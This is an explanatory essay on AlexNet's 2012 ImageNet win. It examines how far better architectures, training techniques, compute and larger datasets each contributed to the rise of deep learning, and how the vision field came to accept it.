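# AlexNet and the rise of deep learning: what better architectures and more data each contributed

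## The claim, and how image recognition worked before 2012

AlexNet is an artificial neural network that names the objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto. In 2012 it won the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), an annual contest in labelling photographs, by a wide margin. Until then, only a minority of computer vision researchers had used deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Deep learning soon became the standard method in the field, and later the basis of most work in artificial intelligence.

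A common explanation for the rise of deep learning is that better architectures and larger datasets together produced better features. An architecture is the way a network's layers are built and connected, and features are the numbers the network computes from an image and uses to produce its final answer. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a short history for the Computer History Museum, adds graphics chips as a third ingredient and concludes, "Each of these needed the other." The textbook by Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), *Dive into Deep Learning*, likewise says that neural networks lacked data and hardware in the 1990s. Both accounts are plausible history, but neither rests on an experiment that changed one ingredient and held the others fixed. Testing the explanation requires such experiments, as well as some idea of what AlexNet replaced.

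### Features designed by hand

Around 2010, an image recognition system had two parts, which researchers built separately. The first used hand-written rules to turn each image into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The second, a classifier, learned from labelled examples which vectors went with which category.

*Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints* (Csurka, Dance and colleagues, 2004) set out the template. Its system first finds distinctive patches in an image. It then describes each patch with SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which measures how strongly the brightness changes in 8 directions at each point of a 4×4 grid over the patch. The resulting 8 × 16 = 128 numbers stay fairly stable when the lighting or camera position changes. HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), another popular descriptor, records edge directions in a similar way over a regular grid of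 cells.

Images differ in how many patches they contain, but the classifier needs vectors of equal length. Csurka and colleagues therefore extracted about 640,000 descriptors from their images and grouped a sample of them into 1,000 clusters with k-means. This algorithm alternates between assigning each point to its nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. The resulting centres are called "visual words". For a new image, the system matches every patch to its nearest word and counts how often each word occurs, so an image with 300 patches becomes a list of 1,000 counts that sum to 300. This "bag of words" records which patterns occur and how often, but not where. The counts then go to a classifier such as a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that separates two categories by the widest margin.

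The dataset had 1,776 images in seven categories. With a simpler classifier than the SVM, the system recognised 76% of the faces and 44% of the buildings.

Counting loses a lot of information, since a patch near the centre of a cluster and one at its edge both add 1 to the tally. The Fisher vector, which Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues (2013) describe in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, keeps more. It replaces the clusters with K overlapping bell-shaped distributions. For each distribution it records whether the image has more matching patches than usual (one number), in which direction their average deviates from the norm (D numbers, where D is the length of a descriptor), and how their spread deviates (D more). The result has (2D + 1)K numbers, or 65,792 with 128-number descriptors and 256 distributions. To recover some of the lost layout, Sánchez and colleagues computed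 one such vector for the whole image and one for each of three horizontal stripes, and joined the four end to end.

Vectors this rich work well with a linear classifier, which only takes a weighted sum of the features. The computation needed to train one grows in proportion to the number of images. The winners of the 2007 and 2008 PASCAL VOC contests, a smaller forerunner of ILSVRC, had used non-linear SVMs, for which it grows with somewhere between the square and the cube of that number. Ten times the images would have required 100 to 1,000 times the computation. Sánchez and colleagues point out that this approach was practical only because the databases were modest in size. So even before 2012, the usefulness of a large dataset depended on whether the representation worked well with a classifier that could be trained on that many images.

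Better feature design also improved results without any change in the data. In *Improving the Fisher Kernel for Large Scale Image Classification*, Perronnin, Sanchez and Mensink (2010) modified the Fisher vector and raised average precision on the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark from 47.9% to 58.3%. Average precision is higher when a system ranks the images that contain an object above those that do not. Gains like this help explain why vision researchers believed, according to Zhang and colleagues, that a cleaner dataset or a better feature extractor mattered far more than any learning algorithm.

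### Features learned from examples

A neural network also computes features, but training determines the rules for computing them. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms many weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same with the results. The multipliers in these sums, called weights, start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce a measure of error on labelled examples.

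Gradient descent adjusts the weights by calculating how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, then moving every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Backpropagation calculates those rates of change efficiently, working from the output back towards the input. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams rediscovered it and published it in 1986, according to Hsu.

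A made-up network with two weights and no non-linear step shows the procedure. The input is 2. The first layer multiplies it by 0.5 to get 1, and the second multiplies that by 3 to get an output of 3. The right answer is 1, so the squared error is (3 − 1)² = 4.

- The error changes at a rate of 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 per unit of output.
- For the second weight the rate is 4 × 1 = 4, because that weight multiplies a 1.
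- To reach the first weight, the signal passes back through the second weight (4 × 3 = 12) and then meets the input (12 × 2 = 24).

Changing each weight by 0.01 times its rate gives new weights of 2.96 and 0.26. The output becomes about 1.54 and the squared error falls from 4 to about 0.29. Real training repeats this over millions of weights and images.

Images pose a problem of scale for such networks. If every number in a layer depends on every pixel of a one-megapixel picture, and the layer is as large as the picture, then the layer needs 10¹² weights, as Zhang and colleagues calculate. Convolution avoids this. A small grid of weights, the kernel, slides across the image; at each position the network multiplies the kernel's entries by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. Zhang and colleagues give this example, with a 3×3 image and a 2×2 kernel:

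| Image | Kernel | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 1 2 | 0 1 | 19 25 |
| 3 4 5 | 2 3 | 37 43 |
| 6 7 8 | | |

The top-left output is 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. Moving the kernel one place to the right gives 1×0 + 2×1 + 4×2 + 5×3 = 25, and the same steps give the lower row.

A kernel can detect a feature such as an edge. The pair (1, −1) subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour, so it outputs zero on flat areas and a nonzero value at a vertical edge. An engineer could write this pair by hand, but Zhang and colleagues started from a random pair, gave the program only an image and the desired edge map, and ran ten steps of gradient descent, which produced (1.05, −0.92). This saves no work for a single edge detector, but nobody knows how to write the kernels for the fourth or fifth layer of a deep network by hand.

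Sliding one small kernel across the whole image cuts the number of weights in such a layer from 10¹² to a few hundred. This builds in two assumptions, called an inductive bias: that nearby pixels are related, and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The network needs fewer examples if the assumptions hold, but it may struggle to fit even its training data if they don't. A good architecture can therefore partly substitute for data, which matters for explaining AlexNet's success. Whether a better design helps more on a large dataset or a small one is still an open question.

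The older systems had much in common with convolutional networks. Sydorov, Sakurada and Lampert, in *Deep Fisher Kernels*, describe the Fisher vector pipeline as alternating linear and non-linear steps, beginning with a gradient filter and local pooling, which is roughly how one would describe a convolutional network. *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification* draws the same analogy. The difference is in which stages are trained on the labels. Csurka and colleagues used the labels to train the classifier and to help choose among candidate vocabularies, but they left SIFT unchanged. In a network trained end to end, each photograph the network misclassifies leads to adjustments in every layer, including the first.

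### ImageNet and its contest

The data came from ImageNet, a project that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began in 2006. *Where have we been?* (Fei-Fei and Deng, 2017), a retrospective by Li and her first doctoral student on the project, describes ImageNet's aim as shifting attention in visual recognition from modelling to data, "lots of data".

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) took the categories for *ImageNet* from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that "husky" sits under "working dog" and "working dog" under "dog". For each category, they queried several image search engines with the synonyms, with the synonyms plus words from the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"), and with translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one in ten search results matched the category, so they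 collected over 10,000 candidate images per category and had people check them.

The project nearly failed because there were so many images to check. Fei-Fei and Deng calculate that checking 10,000 candidate images for each of 40,000 categories three times, at two images a second, would take about 19 years of uninterrupted work. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, made the work feasible by dividing it among some 49,000 workers from 167 countries between 2007 and 2010. Each worker saw a definition and a set of candidates and marked the images that matched. People agree much more readily about which images show cats than about which show Burmese cats, so Deng and colleagues first had at least ten workers vote on a sample from each category. They used those votes to estimate how reliable a given pattern of votes was, then collected votes on each remaining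 image until the confidence was high enough. An independent check found 99.7% of the labels correct. ImageNet opened with 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories and had grown to 14 million images in almost 22,000 categories by 2014.

ILSVRC used a fixed subset of ImageNet. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, report that the 2012 challenge had 1,000 categories, none of them a subcategory of another, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret. PASCAL VOC in 2012 had 20 categories and about 22,000 images.

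Each image carried one label, however many things it showed. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program had no information about which one the annotators had labelled. So each program submitted five guesses per image, and an image counted as an error only if all five were wrong. The share of such images is the top-5 error. The organisers also tried top-1 error, which counts only the best guess, and a hierarchical score that penalised confusing two dog breeds less than confusing a dog with a ship. All three ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used top-5 error alone.

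The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and both winners used hand-designed features and SVMs. The 2011 winner, a team from Xerox's European research centre, had scored 33.6% in 2010 with a training set of almost the same size, so more images cannot explain its improvement. The two tests were not quite the same, though, because the organisers replaced 321 of the categories between the two years.

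### Three versions of the claim

The claim that better architectures and more data produced better features can mean at least three things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

- Separate gains: a better architecture improves features on a given dataset, and more data improves the features of a given architecture.
- Interaction: each ingredient raises the value of the other, so that a better architecture gains more from extra data than an older one does.
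- History: the two ingredients together caused the rise of deep learning after 2012.

The difference between separate gains and interaction is easiest to see with numbers. The accuracies below are invented.

| Invented accuracy (%) | Small dataset | Large dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Older architecture | 50 | 60 |
| Newer architecture | 55 | 65 or 73 |

More data improves the older architecture by 10 points. If it also improves the newer one by 10, the last cell is 65 and the gains add up. If the last cell is 73, more data improved the newer architecture by 18 points, and the extra 8 are the interaction. The interaction can also be negative. If the last cell is 61, more data improved the newer architecture by only 6 points, as one would expect if its inductive bias had been compensating for missing examples.

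Measuring how two changes interact requires testing all four combinations, and studies often test only three. In an early example, Deng and colleagues ran a simple matching method on uncleaned images and then on the cleaned ImageNet, which improved the results. They then ran a stronger method on clean, full-resolution images, which improved them substantially more. This was good evidence that both changes helped, but because they never tested the stronger method on the uncleaned images, they couldn't tell whether the benefit of either change depended on the other.

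Interaction also means there is no single answer to how much each ingredient contributed. With 73 in the last cell, the total gain is 23 points. Adding the data first credits it with 10 points and the architecture with 13, while adding the architecture first credits it with 5 and the data with 18. Both accounts are correct. The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. If more data always removed a fifth of the errors and the newer architecture always removed a tenth, the last cell would be 64, which is a slight negative interaction in percentage points but no interaction in proportional terms. A small interaction may therefore only reflect the choice of scale, while a large one usually remains when the scale changes.

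The historical claim needs a different kind of evidence, about what persuaded people, because good scores don't always change minds. Hsu notes that DanNet, a convolutional network trained on graphics chips, won four image-recognition contests on smaller datasets in 2011 without persuading the field.

Two further factors confuse comparisons of this sort. One is compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training uses. If a network passes over each dataset the same number of times, a dataset ten times larger takes ten times the compute, so the gain from "more data" is partly a gain from longer training. If compute is fixed instead, the network trains on each image of the larger set a tenth as often, which may hide some of the benefit of the extra data. Comparisons of architectures have the same problem, since larger networks need more compute per image. The hardware of the day also shaped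 AlexNet's design. *Resource-Efficient Neural Networks for Embedded Systems* (2020) describes how its convolutions were split into two parallel paths to suit two graphics chips.

The other is the training recipe, meaning everything about training apart from the architecture and the data. Besides data and hardware, Zhang and colleagues mention several techniques that researchers in the 1990s lacked, including better ways to set the initial weights and to prevent overfitting, which is when a network learns accidental features of its training examples. *Representation Learning on Large and Small Data* (2017) sorts AlexNet's novelties, which were all introduced together, into greater size, a function that made training faster, and two techniques against overfitting. One of the techniques, data augmentation, makes altered copies of the training images by flipping, cropping or recolouring them.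 It is part of the recipe by definition, but it works much like extra data. To credit a gain to the architecture, an experimenter has to retrain the older network with the newer recipe first, and many published comparisons skip that step.

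## AlexNet: the 2012 network and why it won

AlexNet grew out of Sutskever's belief that neural networks would keep improving with more training examples. In 2011, Hsu recounts, Sutskever, then a graduate student in Toronto, persuaded a fellow student, Krizhevsky, to train one on ImageNet. Krizhevsky had already written cuda-convnet, a program for training convolutional networks on a graphics chip (GPU), and had used it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories. He extended it to several chips and spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

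Hinton, who advised Krizhevsky and Sutskever, had been asking colleagues what would convince them about neural networks. Jitendra Malik, a sceptical vision researcher, suggested the PASCAL VOC contest. Hinton thought its dataset was too small, so Malik suggested ImageNet. Hinton later said that Sutskever "thought we should do it" and Krizhevsky "made it work".

AlexNet differed from earlier ILSVRC winners in architecture, training recipe and compute all at once. But it was trained on mostly the same images as its rivals, so differences in training data affect some of the comparisons unusually little.

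### From pixels to probabilities

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017; first published in 2012) describes a network with eight layers of trainable weights. The first five are convolutional and the last three are fully connected, meaning that each output of a layer depends on all of that layer's inputs.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton scaled each photograph so that its shorter side measured 256 pixels, cut out the central 256×256 square, and subtracted each pixel's average value over the training set. They did no other preprocessing. The network takes a 224×224 patch of this square with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers.

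The first layer slides 96 kernels over the patch, four pixels at a time. Each kernel covers 11×11 pixels in all three colours and stops at 55 positions in each direction, so the layer outputs 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 numbers. This requires a patch 227 pixels wide, since (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55; the 224 in the paper appears to be a mistake. Max-pooling then shrinks the 55×55 grid to 27×27 by keeping only the largest value in each small window. The network pools again after the second and fifth layers.

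The table lists all eight layers. The last two columns follow from the layer sizes. A convolutional layer uses each weight once at every position, while a fully connected layer uses each weight once per image.

| Layer | Kernels or units | Output | Weights | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 96 of 11×11×3 | 55×55×96 | 35,000 | 105 million |
| Convolutional 2 | 256 of 5×5×48 | 27×27×256 | 307,000 | 224 million |
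| Convolutional 3 | 384 of 3×3×256 | 13×13×384 | 885,000 | 150 million |
| Convolutional 4 | 384 of 3×3×192 | 13×13×384 | 664,000 | 112 million |
| Convolutional 5 | 256 of 3×3×192 | 13×13×256 | 442,000 | 75 million |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 37.7 million | 38 million |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 17 million |
| Fully connected 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.1 million | 4 million |
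| Total (before rounding) | | | 61 million | 724 million |

AlexNet has about 60 million parameters, according to its paper, and most of them are in the fully connected layers near the end. The convolutional layers do 92% of the arithmetic with 4% of the weights.

The last layer produces one score for each of the 1,000 categories. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Training increases the average log probability the network assigns to the correct label.

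Training turned many of the 96 kernels in the first layer into detectors of edges and stripes at particular angles and widths, much like the ones engineers had designed by hand. Others responded to blobs of colour. The 4,096 numbers computed for each image just before the final layer were more novel. Krizhevsky and colleagues took five test images and looked up the training images with the most similar lists of numbers. For a dog or an elephant they got other dogs or elephants, often in quite different poses, even though the pixels had little in common. Five examples are too few to measure how reliably this happens, but they suggest that the features track the kind of object in the picture.

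### What each technique added

Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked the rectified linear unit (ReLU) as the most important novelty in their architecture. The usual non-linear function had been tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens towards −1 and 1. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of that curve. At an input of 3, that slope is about 0.01, so almost none of the signal reaches earlier layers. The ReLU, max(0, x), has a slope of 1 for every positive input.

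In a test on CIFAR-10, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than the same network with tanh. The paper gives no accuracy for AlexNet with tanh, so this comparison shows only a gain in speed. But at the same ratio, a six-day training run would have taken five weeks with tanh, and Krizhevsky could have tried only about ten versions in his year of adjustments.

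They ranked the use of two GPUs second. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for a network of the size they wanted, so they put half the kernels on each. Kernels in the second, fourth and fifth layers take input only from the same card, so the table lists a depth of 48 for the second layer even though the first has 96 kernels. The third layer and the fully connected layers take input from both cards.

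Response normalization reduces a kernel's output where neighbouring kernels respond strongly. It divides each kernel's output *a* at a given position by (2 + 0.0001 × S)^0.75, where S is the sum of the squared outputs of that kernel and its four nearest neighbours at the same position. The last architectural novelty was to space the 3×3 pooling windows only two steps apart, so that they overlap.

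The training recipe included two more techniques, both meant to reduce overfitting. A label for one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits, so the 1.2 million labels supplied about 12 million bits to constrain 60 million weights. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that this was not enough to prevent overfitting.

To reduce overfitting, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton relied mainly on data augmentation. They trained the network on random 224×224 patches of each 256×256 image and on the patches' mirror images. This made the training set 2,048 times larger, though the examples were highly repetitive. They also shifted each image's colours at random along the directions in which ImageNet's colours vary most, to teach the network to ignore changes in lighting.

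The other remedy for overfitting was dropout. At every training step, each unit in the first two fully connected layers had a 50% chance of being switched off, so no unit could rely on any particular other unit being present. At test time all units were on and their outputs were halved, which approximates averaging the predictions of a huge number of networks that share weights. Dropout about doubled the number of training steps needed.

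Training otherwise used fairly ordinary gradient descent. Each update used 128 images and carried over part of the previous step, and Krizhevsky cut the step size by a factor of ten by hand whenever the validation error stopped falling. Training ran for ninety passes through the data, or about 840,000 updates.

Krizhevsky and colleagues report these effects on ImageNet, in percentage points of error:

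| Change | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs, against one with half the kernels in most convolutional layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Response normalization | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Random colour shifts | over 1 | no figure |
| Averaging predictions over ten patches of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Keeping a middle layer instead of removing it | about 2 | no figure |
| Random patches and mirror images | no figure | no figure |
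| Dropout | no figure | no figure |

The two techniques with blank rows may well be the ones that mattered most. According to the paper, the network overfitted substantially when either was left out, and without the random patches the team would have had to use a much smaller network.

The first row reflects the network's size more than its split across GPUs. It also understates the benefit of size, because the one-GPU network kept the full-sized fully connected layers, which hold most of the weights.

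Removing a layer was meant to test the effect of depth, and the loss of 2 points is striking for layers that each hold only about 1% of the weights. But the third, fourth and fifth layers each account for 10% to 21% of the arithmetic, so removing one also reduced the network's computation. The paper doesn't report a shallower network with wider layers to make up the difference, which would have separated the effect of depth from that of computation.

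The six measured effects on top-1 error add up to about 8 points, the same as AlexNet's entire lead over the best earlier method on the same images. Each effect was measured by changing one thing, usually with the others in place, and such effects rarely add up exactly, so the total doesn't show that a plain convolutional network would only have matched the earlier method. Still, it makes it doubtful that learned features would have won by so much without careful engineering.

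### The compute

One forward pass through AlexNet takes about 1.43 billion operations by the usual count. The table of layers gives nearly the same total, 1.45 billion, from 724 million multiplications, each paired with an addition. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report 630 million connections in their slides (2012) for the contest workshop, which share the paper's title. At two operations per connection, that would make 1.26 billion.

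The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, since backpropagation has to work out rates of change for each layer's inputs as well as for its weights. Training on one image therefore takes three times 1.43 billion operations, and 90 passes through 1.2 million images take

3 × 1.43 × 10⁹ × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The GTX 580 was a $500 gaming card that could perform at most 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second. Two of them running at full speed for five to six days could have performed between 1.4 and 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The training therefore used roughly 30% of the cards' theoretical capacity, which is plausible for a program that also had to move data between memory and processors. The figure covers one final network and excludes the year of trial runs.

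Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, estimated that good GPU code ran 50 to 100 times faster than serial code on a standard computer. At that ratio, training AlexNet on a single ordinary processor would have taken between one and a half and three years. They also estimated that the computers of 2011 were more than 60,000 times faster than those of the early 1990s, on which training would have taken roughly 100,000 years. These figures are rough because they apply a speed-up measured on other networks, but no plausible correction would make training AlexNet feasible in 1992, even for someone who had its design and all of ImageNet.

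### Reading the results as an experiment

Krizhevsky and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the 2010 edition of ILSVRC, the only one with public test labels. All the systems below used the same training set and the same 1,000 categories.

| System, tested on ILSVRC-2010 | Top-1 error (%) | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contest winner: six classifiers on hand-designed features, averaged | 47.1 | 28.2 |
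| Best result published since: Fisher vectors, two classifiers averaged | 45.7 | 25.7 |
| AlexNet, one patch per test image | 39.0 | 18.3 |
| AlexNet, ten patches per test image | 37.5 | 17.0 |

(The conference's web page for Krizhevsky and colleagues (2012) still shows an abstract with slightly worse figures, 39.7% and 18.9%.)

AlexNet and the Fisher vector system used the same photographs, so the drop in error from 25.7% to 17.0% can't come from collecting more of them. It must come from the architecture, the training recipe and the compute, and the experiment does not separate these three. AlexNet's random patches complicate this slightly because they act like extra data, but they were cut from photographs that the Fisher vector team also had.

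A second comparison used a much larger part of ImageNet, with 8.9 million images in 10,184 categories, half for training and half for testing. A version of AlexNet with a sixth convolutional layer had a top-5 error of 40.9%, against 60.9% for the best published method. AlexNet's lead grew from 8.7 percentage points in the first comparison to 20 in the second, but this is weak evidence that the better architecture gained more from the larger dataset. AlexNet's top-5 error was about a third lower than the rival method's in both cases. The two comparisons also differed in the number of categories, the rival method and AlexNet's depth, and the second had only about 440 training images per category, against 1,200 in the first.

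Anyone can tune a system to a public test set, so the 2012 contest, with its secret labels, is a useful check.

| System, ILSVRC-2012 | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|
| Runner-up: several classifiers on Fisher vectors, averaged | 26.2 |
| One AlexNet | 18.2 |
| Five AlexNets, averaged | 16.4 |
| One network with a sixth convolutional layer, pretrained on 15 million images | 16.6 |
| The five AlexNets and two pretrained networks, averaged | 15.3 |

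The single-network scores were measured on the validation images, but Krizhevsky and colleagues found that validation and test errors differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

Of the 10.9-point margin, 8.0 points came from a single network trained on the contest's images, 1.8 from averaging five such networks, and 1.1 from adding two networks that had also trained on other images. The runner-up averaged several classifiers too, so the fairest comparison is arguably between the five-network average's 16.4% error and the runner-up's 26.2%. By any of these measures, most of the improvement came from better use of the same images.

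The pretrained network is the closest the paper comes to testing the effect of more data. Krizhevsky and colleagues first trained it to sort all of ImageNet as of autumn 2011, about 15 million images, into 22,000 categories, then continued training it on the contest's 1,000 categories. Its top-5 error was 1.6 points lower than the ordinary AlexNet's, and its top-1 error was 1.7 points lower. But it had an extra convolutional layer as well as more than ten times as many training images, and the paper doesn't report results for the six-layer network without the extra images or the five-layer network with them. Elsewhere in the paper, removing a single layer raises top-1 error by about 2 points. The extra layer could therefore account for all of the gain or hardly any of it.

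The paper also doesn't report training AlexNet on a fraction of the images, such as a tenth, so it doesn't show how fast the network's advantage would have shrunk with less data. Krizhevsky and colleagues argue that a large network needs a large dataset, and the overfitting they had to reduce makes this very plausible.

### ImageNet without deep networks

The contest's first two years in effect tested ImageNet without deep learning. Hand-designed features lowered the winning error only modestly in that time, and the 2012 runner-up, which still used them, did no better than the 2011 winner. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how little attention ImageNet received in this period. A large dataset was not enough to transform the older methods, at least within three years.

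Toronto was not the only group to try neural networks on ImageNet. LibreTexts' *Recent progress in image recognition* discusses a network that Quoc Le and colleagues at Stanford and Google presented in 2012. They used 16 million ImageNet images in 20,000 categories, more images than the contest offered, and their design differed in many details from a standard convolutional network. Their results can't be compared directly with AlexNet's contest scores because the categories were different.

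### Convolutional networks without ImageNet

Convolutional networks had been tested without ImageNet long before 2012. In 1989 Yann LeCun compared five small networks on 480 images of handwritten digits, using 320 for training and 160 for testing. All five fitted the training images perfectly. On the test images, a network with one fully connected hidden layer got 87.0% right, while the best convolutional network got 98.4% with a third as many independent weights (1,060 against 3,214). The data were identical, so the gap came from the architecture. However, the test probably overstates the benefit of convolution, because the 480 images were 120 drawings, each in four horizontal positions. The test set therefore contained shifted copies of training images, and convolution is good at coping with shifts.

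LeCun's group at Bell Labs developed this line into LeNet, whose 1998 version has the same general plan as AlexNet: convolutions alternating with a step that shrinks the grid, then fully connected layers. It had about 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many as AlexNet. Banks used LeNet to read cheques, and by 2001 systems built around it were reading an estimated 20 million a day. But it did not take over computer vision. Dive into Deep Learning's *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)* notes that nobody had yet shown such networks to be practical on larger, more realistic datasets, and that other methods such as SVMs often did better.

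DanNet came much closer. Dan Cireşan and others built this family of networks in Jürgen Schmidhuber's lab in Switzerland. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, January 2011) describes how they trained convolutional networks with max-pooling on GPUs, including two GTX 580s, the model that Krizhevsky used. They also found that adding layers reduced the error on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, from 1.02% with two hidden layers to 0.35% with seven.

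An experiment by Cireşan and colleagues suggests that building human knowledge about images into a network helps most when the training examples have little variety. NORB, a set of photographs of toys, has only five different toys per category in its training set. Putting a fixed, hand-designed contrast filter in front of the network cut the error on NORB from 7.86% to 3.94%. The same kind of filter made little or no difference on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have thousands of training examples per category.

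In *2011*, an essay on his own website, Schmidhuber (2021) argues that DanNet deserves the credit that usually goes to AlexNet. By his account, DanNet won all four contests it entered between May 2011 and September 2012, which covered Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, image segmentation and cancer detection in medical images. (Hsu places all four in 2011, but two were in 2012, the last one 20 days before AlexNet's submission.) In the traffic sign contest, its error was 0.56%, compared with about 1.2% for humans. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) calls this the first superhuman result in a controlled contest of visual pattern recognition.

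He also plays down what AlexNet added. He traces the ReLU to Kunihiko Fukushima in 1969 and dropout to a technique that Stephen Hanson published in 1990, and complains that the AlexNet paper cites neither. He says both helped but were "not really required to win vision contests". He thinks the important step was using GPUs to speed up known methods.

He has a strong case on the design. DanNet already combined convolution, max-pooling, GPU training, randomly distorted training images and the averaging of several networks, and Krizhevsky and colleagues call their two-card layout "somewhat similar" to it. DanNet also won its contests with tanh, so ReLU was not needed to win them. It is unclear whether the same holds for ImageNet, where DanNet never competed. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that their much larger network overfitted badly without dropout.

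Compute doesn't explain the difference in impact either. Cireşan and colleagues report that training the 25 networks of their traffic sign system took 37 hours on four GPUs, or 148 card-hours. Training one AlexNet took 240 to 290 card-hours. The Swiss group could probably have trained a network of AlexNet's size if it had chosen to use its GPU time that way.

The standard reply to Schmidhuber, which Hsu also gives, is that DanNet's datasets were small, and most of them were. The traffic sign system trained on 26,640 images, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. But Cireşan and colleagues also trained a network on 938,679 handwritten Chinese characters in 3,755 categories, which is nearly as many images as ILSVRC had and almost four times as many categories. They cut the error from the previous best of 10.01% to 6.5%, and noted that the training would have taken more than a year without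 GPUs.

If a large dataset had been all that was missing, this result should have drawn more attention. The images were small characters on plain backgrounds, each with 48×48 brightness values. AlexNet's patches had 65 times as many values and showed everyday objects from any angle, often off-centre and among clutter. Specialists in hand-designed features had also been competing on ImageNet for two years, so a win there was a win over their best work. The kind of images and the competition therefore make a more convincing reply to Schmidhuber than the number of images does.

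In their 2017 epilogue, Krizhevsky and colleagues thank the people who spent years developing convolutional networks, but say that Li and her team supplied "the essential missing ingredient", a labelled dataset large enough to show what neural networks could do. This account may well be right, but their experiments can't confirm it, because nearly all of them kept the dataset fixed, and the one network trained on many more images also had an extra layer.

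## How the field changed its mind after 2012

Malik had told Hinton that vision researchers would be convinced only by results on the kind of photographs they used themselves. In a 2017 commentary for Communications of the ACM, Malik recalls that they thought little of neural networks. His colleagues regarded MNIST and CIFAR as "toy datasets", and researchers joked that having "neural networks" in its title made a paper less likely to get into NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. AlexNet's result on ImageNet met Malik's condition, but most of the field was convinced only after other groups had spent a year or two testing it.

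### The workshop in Florence

Krizhevsky presented the results in October 2012 at a European Conference on Computer Vision workshop in Florence. Understanding AI describes a standing-room-only audience that included Fei-Fei Li, who had planned to skip the event and until then had thought of the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". After the talk, LeCun told the audience that AlexNet was "an unequivocal turning point" for their field. He had worked on convolutional networks for more than twenty years and needed little persuading, but according to Hsu, the veteran vision researchers in the room did need it.

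Malik was there too, and remembers that everyone was impressed but that people argued about how general the result was. Some doubted that success at labelling whole images would carry over to object detection, in which a program has to find each object and draw a box around it. Others wondered whether another group could repeat the result. People also worried, on theoretical grounds, that gradient descent might get stuck in a poor local minimum, a set of weights that no small change can improve even though much better ones exist. These doubts were reasonable, and one team's win couldn't settle them.

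Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a company, DNNresearch, so that a large firm could hire them by buying it. Google bought it within months for $44 million. Because Google was investing in three particular people, the purchase is weak evidence of what vision researchers believed at the time.

### From one team to nearly all of them

ILSVRC had been losing entrants before AlexNet. Russakovsky and colleagues list 11 teams in 2010, 4 in 2011 and 6 in 2012. The count rose to 24 in 2013, when the "vast majority" used deep convolutional networks, and to 36 in 2014, when almost all did.

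The 2013 scores settled the worry that other teams might not be able to repeat AlexNet's result. Of the eighteen teams that entered the classification task that year, sixteen beat the 2012 runner-up's error rate of 26.2%, and nine beat the 16.4% that AlexNet had achieved using only the contest's images. One of the nine was Andrew Howard, a consultant who entered alone and scored 13.6%. The winning entry, from the start-up Clarifai, scored 11.7% and also lists a single contributor, Matthew Zeiler.

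Some of AlexNet's defeated rivals came back, and their scores show how much they gained on an unchanged set of training images:

| Top-5 error (%) | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Oxford | 27.0 | 15.2 | 7.3 |
| University of Amsterdam | 29.6 | 14.3 | 12.1 |
| University of Tokyo | 26.2 | 24.4 | 18.3 |

Oxford had entered Fisher vectors in 2012. By 2014 its team was training convolutional networks with up to 19 layers.

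Hand-designed features lasted a year longer in object detection. The Amsterdam team won the 2013 detection task with colour descriptors and used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores. R-CNN, developed by Ross Girshick, Malik and others at Berkeley, changed this. It picks out regions of an image that might contain an object and runs a modified AlexNet on each. Malik writes that it made state-of-the-art detection possible on PASCAL VOC, the dataset Hinton had thought too small. The small dataset was enough because the network had already been trained on ImageNet. Nine of the 14 detection teams listed for 2014 used R-CNN or cited it.

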